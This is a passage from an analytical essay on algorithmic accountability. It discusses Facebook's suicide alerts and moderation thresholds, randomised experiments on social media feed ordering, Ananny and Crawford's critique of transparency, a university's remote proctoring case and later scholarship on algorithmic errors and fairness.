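Facebook's suicide alerts show the power to decide when a prediction leads to action. In 2017 the company began using software to detect language that expresses suicidal thoughts. According to Ananny's account, a post that passes certain thresholds triggers an alert that sends emergency responders to check on the person. Waiting for more posts would provide better evidence, but help might come too late, while acting on the first post could send responders to someone who was quoting a song. Ananny also wonders whether people who know about the alerts will stop writing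 about suicide on Facebook, and whether their friends will rely on the software instead of looking out for them.

Whether an account crosses a threshold can depend on when it is checked. When Facebook staff discussed whether to remove the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones from Instagram, the threshold for removal was at least 30 per cent of an account's content breaking the rules "at a given point in time". An account with 35 offending posts out of 100 would be over the limit. If its owner left those posts up but added 20 harmless ones before anyone checked, the share would fall to 29 per cent and the account would no longer meet the threshold.

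People can have very little time to respond. In Crawford's Reddit case, users who doubted the accusation against the missing student had less than an hour before news organisations began to repeat it.

A company's choice of threshold also affects how long corrections take. Suppose that, in the invented example, everyone who lost an innocent post appealed, and each appeal took a reviewer five minutes. The looser setting would create 1,650 hours of work, which would take twenty reviewers working eight hours a day more than ten days. The stricter setting would create about 413 hours, which would take them under three days. Under either setting, a post announcing a meeting that same evening would be restored too late, even though the company would count the error as corrected.

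### Experiments on the order of the feed

Large randomised experiments have tested what happens when people see a different feed. They mainly concern the power to decide the order in which people see things. None of those described here varied how soon a company acts on a prediction or how long users have to appeal.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment, run with Meta around the 2020 US election. The researchers randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users either to a feed with the newest posts first or to the normal algorithm. Users with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language. Yet over three months the change did not significantly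 affect their political knowledge or polarisation, including affective polarisation (dislike of the other party's supporters).

Meta was changing Facebook's normal feed during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 emergency measures in that period to limit false claims about voter fraud. The experiment had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent around that time, and they think the emergency measures may explain much of the difference between the feeds. The two studies define untrustworthy content differently, so one figure can't simply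 be subtracted from the other, but the experiment took place in an unusual period and its result may not hold at other times.

A chronological feed is also algorithmic. It follows a rule about time, newest first, which helps people who post often. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that such a feed still contains posts that a user's friends found through recommendations and then shared. Recommendations may also have shaped whom the user follows.

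In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier exposure to the algorithmic feed has lasting effects. In the summer of 2023 they paid active American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Because the researchers knew which feed each person had used before, they could study the effects of switching the algorithm on separately from those of switching it off.

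Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who changed to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities than those who stayed, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept arriving after they returned to the chronological feed. That would also explain why the 2020 experiment, which only switched the algorithm off, found so little. Neither change affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

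This is the best evidence that the effects of controlling a feed can last after the feed is gone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of order, because X's algorithm also adds posts from accounts that people don't follow. The people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, may also differ from the rest in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not measure. The effect also depends on what X promotes, which can change. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's algorithmic feed still showed more right-leaning content than the chronological one, and 39 per cent more toxic content.

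An experiment published in *Science* in 2025 comes closer to testing order by itself. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange X's feed without the company's help (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024, an earlier version of the paper). A language model marked political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. For a week, the extension moved these posts far down one group's feeds without deleting any. That group's feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, the extension inserted extra hostile posts, and feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. In total, 1,256 people completed the two experiments.

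Users could still find the lowered posts if they kept scrolling, but their exposure to them fell by 91 per cent. Moving a post to the bottom of a long feed is therefore nearly the same as removing it. People reported changes in anger and sadness while scrolling, but these changes did not show up in the survey afterwards. The experiment was too short to show whether the warmer feelings lasted.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. They compared five new ranking methods with the platforms' own. Taken together, the new methods reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, but it equals about two and a half years of the average rise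 in American polarisation. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and they reported somewhat worse experiences.

Only two of the five methods reordered posts without adding or replacing any. One moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and had no significant effect on polarisation. The other also moved insults and outrage down, and polarisation fell by 0.042 standard deviations. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, so it is not clear that moving bad posts down matters more than moving good ones up.

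The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people read social media on their phones, and it changed the feeds of a few thousand volunteers among millions of other users. Politicians and publishers therefore had no reason to write differently. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) makes a similar point about the 2020 experiment, which could not measure how ranking changes what people post. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because people who want attention would start to write more constructively. They may be right, but publishers gave books away to rise in Amazon's ranking, and politicians might likewise learn to imitate whatever the software classifies as compassion.

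## Influence on research into algorithmic accountability

Algorithmic accountability is the duty of those who build and run algorithmic systems to explain them, answer for them and face consequences. Many proposals for achieving it rely on transparency, in the hope that outsiders who can look inside a system will be able to judge it. Ananny's definition of an algorithm as an arrangement of code, people, institutions and norms gives a reason to doubt this, because someone who inspects the code sees only one part of the algorithm. Ananny and Kate Crawford, who had also written for the special issue, took up this problem in *Seeing without knowing*, which appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2018.

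### Seeing, knowing and governing

In "Seeing without Knowing", Ananny and Kate Crawford criticize the transparency ideal, the belief that seeing inside a system is enough to understand and govern it. Seeing inside a system may not be enough to understand it, and understanding it may not be enough to govern it. Uber's drivers can see the company's average weekly cut without knowing which trips cost them most, and even if they knew, they would need a union, a court or a better offer from a competitor to change their pay.

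*Seeing without knowing* sets out ten limits of transparency, and those that later scholars repeat mostly concern power, understanding, time and harm. On power, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, cites the article for the point that organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or a government pressures them. On understanding, Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues note in *The Ethics of Algorithms*, a survey of the field, that a company can give users so much information that the algorithm becomes more opaque to them.

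Companies keep changing their systems, so even a correct description soon goes out of date. Google, for example, revises its main search algorithm continually. Tsamados and colleagues cite Ananny and Crawford for the view that most of the people affected could never keep up. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) cites the article's warning that visibility can also do harm, by weakening the people it exposes and strengthening untrustworthy actors. A lender that published every credit decision, for example, would be more open but would harm its borrowers.

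Ananny and Crawford do not think a model can be transparent on its own, and they sketch another typology of accountability that starts from the limits of transparency. In practice, a regulator would first ask who will use a disclosure, what they could do with it and how soon the system will change, and only then decide which documents to demand. Tsamados and colleagues report a more modest demand from the article, that companies providing algorithms should at least help the public discuss them.

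Outsiders may still need disclosure, even though its limits mean it isn't enough. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* argues that researchers who don't understand an industry's practices cannot describe its effects on society, let alone propose improvements.

Vendors of hiring software, for example, advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) reports knowing of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its software predicts how well people do the job. Journalists who tested one video-interview tool from outside found that digitally adding a bookshelf behind a candidate produced a much higher score for the same video. That result is damning, but an auditor would need the vendor's data to find out whether the scores have any connection with job performance.

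### Where was the error in the exam?

Ananny's 2022 essay builds on the 2016 article's idea of an assemblage, but shifts the focus from seeing systems to explaining their failures. Its main case comes from his own university, the University of Southern California, which moved its teaching online in March 2020. Some students had to take exams under remote proctoring software. Such software locks the student's computer, records keystrokes and mouse movements, and uses the camera and microphone to detect sounds, movements and gazes that it associates with cheating. It flags these, and staff decide whether anyone cheated.

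Ananny sat on a task force that investigated whether the software treated students of colour differently. The task force confirmed that it made more errors with dark-skinned students because of its face-detection component. The vendor suggested that students of colour light their faces from the front and keep their heads still. It also promised an update, but said the university could not have the improvement independently verified. Ananny's own case therefore supports the argument for disclosure, since the university needed to know the new error rate and could not check it.

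The task force found other places where the error might be. The software required a quiet room with nobody walking past, which poorer students were probably less likely to have. Staff might start to believe that Black students cheated more if a supposedly neutral program kept flagging them. And the university taught large classes, which brought in tuition fees at little extra cost and depended on standardised exams that few people could supervise.

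In January 2021 the provost accepted the task force's recommendation to stop using Respondus Monitor, mainly because the program was unreliable. Ananny thinks this treated the problem too narrowly, as a technical fault in one product. The university could have dropped all automated surveillance of students, including plagiarism detection, or made classes smaller, or relied on an honour code.

This fairly describes what the university left alone, but it is less convincing as advice. The narrow diagnosis let one official remove the program within a year, whereas smaller classes would have needed a new budget. The task force had also found no evidence that the software had harmed or discriminated against anyone. When a camera fails to find a face, no one has yet been accused, and such failures would have been weak evidence for redesigning a university's teaching.

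The essay then sketches a typology of errors, sorted by how people explain them. Engineers who blame a biased dataset collect more data, and may never ask whether the system should exist. When Amazon blamed the ACLU's choice of threshold for Rekognition's false matches, it drew attention away from its own default setting. In Ananny's account, Tesla defended risky modes of its driving software as part of improving its autopilot. That explanation implied there was nothing to repair, although other people on the road had never agreed to join an experiment.

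The typology classifies explanations more than errors, so people can't use it to determine which explanation is correct. Sometimes the dataset really is the problem. The typology is useful for making people notice that they tend to pick the explanation with the easiest remedy.

### Making an error public

Ananny argues that an error becomes a public problem when people think that they cannot opt out of it, that its consequences are shared and that it requires collective action. People create a public problem by connecting failures that each of them experienced alone, much as Dewey's public forms around a shared issue. Errors in the proctoring software fit this description, since students usually could not refuse the software and still take the exam.

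The essay also gives an airline example. TUI's software treated passengers registered as "Miss" as children, entering a weight of about 77 pounds for each instead of about 152, and so miscalculated the load on its flights. Passengers could not have known this, but the UK's existing agency for investigating air accidents uncovered the mistake, and the airline changed its software. There was no such agency for exam software, so somebody had to make its errors public.

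In *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, Shaffer Shane (2023) uses Ananny's essay to study how people do that work. In September 2020, a Twitter user posted two long images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. Twitter's software cropped images to fit the page, and both times it kept McConnell and cut out Obama. Other users copied the format with different faces, including characters from *The Simpsons*. Twitter later stopped using the algorithm and said it had been wrong to use any algorithm for this task.

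Shaffer Shane suggests that the campaign worked because the test was easy to copy and a screenshot of the result made sense anywhere, even in a newspaper. The posts also made a simple accusation, that the algorithm was racist, rather than blaming a complicated arrangement of people and machines. This is awkward for Ananny, because blaming the algorithm alone seems to have been more effective in getting it removed, even though the wider account explains the cause better. Twitter's own audit traced the bias to records of where people's eyes move when they look at pictures. One successful campaign is limited evidence, however, and does not show how many similar posts Twitter ignored.

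Ananny and Hudson (2025), in *Oops?*, extend the discussion to failures in any arrangement of people and machines. In the article, which introduces a collection of short essays, they ask who has the power to diagnose a failure, repair it and assign responsibility. The article discusses maintenance, the routine work that keeps systems going, more than the 2022 essay does. It cites a history of "DLL hell", a fault in Microsoft Windows. Many programs relied on shared files that Microsoft failed to keep standard, and the programs became unstable as altered versions spread.

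The most worrying example in Ananny and Hudson's collection comes from Los Angeles. During the fires of January 2025, a technical fault sent false evacuation alerts to people's phones, and officials feared that residents would ignore the next accurate one. Such an error can therefore do its worst damage after someone has corrected it. Another essay describes healthcare companies that knowingly use faulty decision software for financial gain, so "error" may be the wrong word for what happens to their patients. Other essays cover live music and football refereeing, and Ananny and Hudson say they are not trying to tell one coherent story. The collection gives readers more cases but no sharper test of which errors are public problems.

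### What other scholars cite

The survey by Tsamados and colleagues lists *Seeing without knowing* among its references but not Ananny's 2016 article. The omission is little evidence of what they thought of the article, because it appeared before the period their search covered, November 2016 to March 2020. They found 4,891 papers, reviewed 118 in full and added 37 other works.

The survey by Tsamados and colleagues updates a 2016 one by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues and keeps its list of six ethical concerns. Three are about evidence, which can be inconclusive, inscrutable or misguided. The others are unfair outcomes, transformative effects and the difficulty of tracing who is responsible. Inconclusive evidence covers some of what Ananny discusses under probability, and inscrutable evidence covers some of what he means by observation. Tsamados and colleagues also come close to his idea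 of convening when they discuss group privacy, because they note that people may never escape profiling if a system can infer things about them from others like them. None of the six concerns is about timing, so someone who used only this list could miss problems such as an alert that comes too late or an appeal that takes a week.

Dourish cites the 2016 article only briefly, as does Ananny in the 2022 essay, and neither uses the four concepts in the article's title. Shaffer Shane builds more on Ananny's work, but on the essay about errors. Later writers therefore seem to have found the article's definition more useful than its four concepts.

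Several papers cite *Seeing without knowing* in a passage on the limits of transparency, then recommend transparency anyway. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) both do this. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) credits Ananny and Crawford with a ten-point typology in a section on limitations and unintended consequences. This is a reasonable but light use of the article. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) makes more use of it, applying the phrase "seeing without knowing" to information about language models that doesn't help people to understand them or achieve anything. It warns that such information can give users a false sense of power.

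### If everyone contributed, who answers?

Ananny and Hudson write that public problems need binding judgments of cause and accountability. The main criticism of Ananny's approach is that it makes these judgments harder to reach. In the proctoring case, the error was in the face detection, the vendor's advice, the university's purchasing and the economics of large classes, so each party could truthfully blame the others.

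Companies already distance themselves from morally suspect actions by blaming algorithms, a practice that Tsamados and colleagues discuss using Rubel, Castro and Pham's term "agency laundering". ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system offered a category called "Jew hater", with more than 2,200 members. The system suggested further categories to widen the audience, and Facebook approved ProPublica's test advertisement with minor changes. The company explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users typed in their profiles, and that it had never intended this. That explanation somewhat resembles an analysis of an assemblage in which users, software and advertisers all play a part.

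The best reply is that causing something and having a duty to correct it are different. Thousands of users helped to create the category, but only Facebook had built a system that turned their words into a product, and only Facebook could withdraw it. A wide description of the causes can even produce more duties than a narrow one, provided that someone matches each fault with a party able to correct it. The proctoring case could be divided like this:

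| Fault | Who could correct it, and how |
|---|---|
| Face detection makes more errors with dark-skinned students | The vendor, by improving the software and letting others test it |
| The software expects a quiet, private room | The university, by providing rooms or setting another kind of exam |
| Staff may treat a flag as proof of cheating | Departments, by training staff and giving students an appeal |
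| Large classes depend on supervised, timed exams | The university's leaders, by paying for smaller classes |

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote the survey, proposes a more demanding rule. Everyone whose actions helped cause the outcome is fully responsible by default, however many others contributed, unless there is a reason to excuse them. A student who put up with the proctoring software helped keep it in use, but has a good excuse because refusing would have meant missing the exam. The vendor would struggle to find a good excuse.

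Floridi separates responsibility from intention and punishment, because the aim is to correct mistakes and improve how everyone in the network behaves. This only partly answers the criticism, because accountability also includes facing consequences. Under a rule that makes five parties fully responsible for repairs, a court or regulator would still have to rank them to decide which should compensate a student who failed a course. Ananny's framework can help identify the parties to consider, but it doesn't provide a way to rank them.

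### Too thin for politics

Jaton and Vinck (2022), in *Politicizing algorithms by other means*, have the opposite worry about definitions. They think the ordinary definition of an algorithm, a computerised method that turns inputs into outputs to solve a problem in the best possible way, gives people too little to argue about. It leads people to ask about speed and correctness while assuming that somebody has chosen the right problem.

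Jaton and Vinck begin with a loop that Ziewitz described in the introduction to the 2016 special issue. Algorithms are powerful, so people want to regulate them. But algorithms are also inscrutable, which makes them seem even more powerful and renews the demand for regulation. To explain why this loop continues, Jaton and Vinck draw on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who distinguished several ways one issue can be political at different times. For example, the shape of New Orleans's flood defences was a routine matter for engineers until Hurricane Katrina made it a public controversy, and then a question of whether the government could protect its citizens.

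Jaton and Vinck argue that critics have made the public worry about algorithms and legislators have responded with procedures, such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act proposed in the US in 2019 and the European Union's proposed AI Act of 2021. They think a confrontation should have come in between, in which people worked out who their allies and adversaries were. They want historians and ethnographers to help by showing how people make algorithms, which would give opponents more to dispute.

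Ananny's definition provides some of this. Someone who hears that a feed "optimises relevance" has little to object to, but they can object to a sales target or the managers who set it. But a fuller description alone doesn't identify an adversary, and the proctoring case shows how a long list of causes can end in a quiet administrative decision. Jaton and Vinck may also be too dismissive of procedures. The European proposal has become law, and Narayanan says it takes a comprehensive approach to accountability for high-risk systems, though he leaves open whether companies will do more than comply superficially.

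### Fairness in an organisation

Narayanan reaches a conclusion close to Ananny's by a different route, examining about a decade of attempts to make algorithms statistically fair. The resemblance is not evidence of influence. Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the organisation, the people it judges and the society around them, so asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is a category error.

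After Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. This happened because judges in different regions responded to the scores differently, and those in mostly white rural counties became more lenient. The scores were no more biased than the judges had been, so an audit of the scores alone would have missed the cause. Even equal treatment might not make the system just, because it could still jail people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit.

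Narayanan's account is easier to apply than Ananny's because it divides an organisation's decisions into three levels: its goals, the policies meant to achieve them, and the judgments that staff or software make about individuals. It also gives measurement a larger role. In a study Narayanan describes, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. A company that has to weigh wrongly removed posts against missed threats could ask its users similar questions.

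But such answers only inform a choice of values. A 2016 investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas by cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust but doubts that scholars can settle how large a gap is acceptable or how much of the country's racial history one company must make up for. Those questions belong to democratic politics, and Narayanan complains that fairness researchers have mostly avoided the slow work of changing public opinion.
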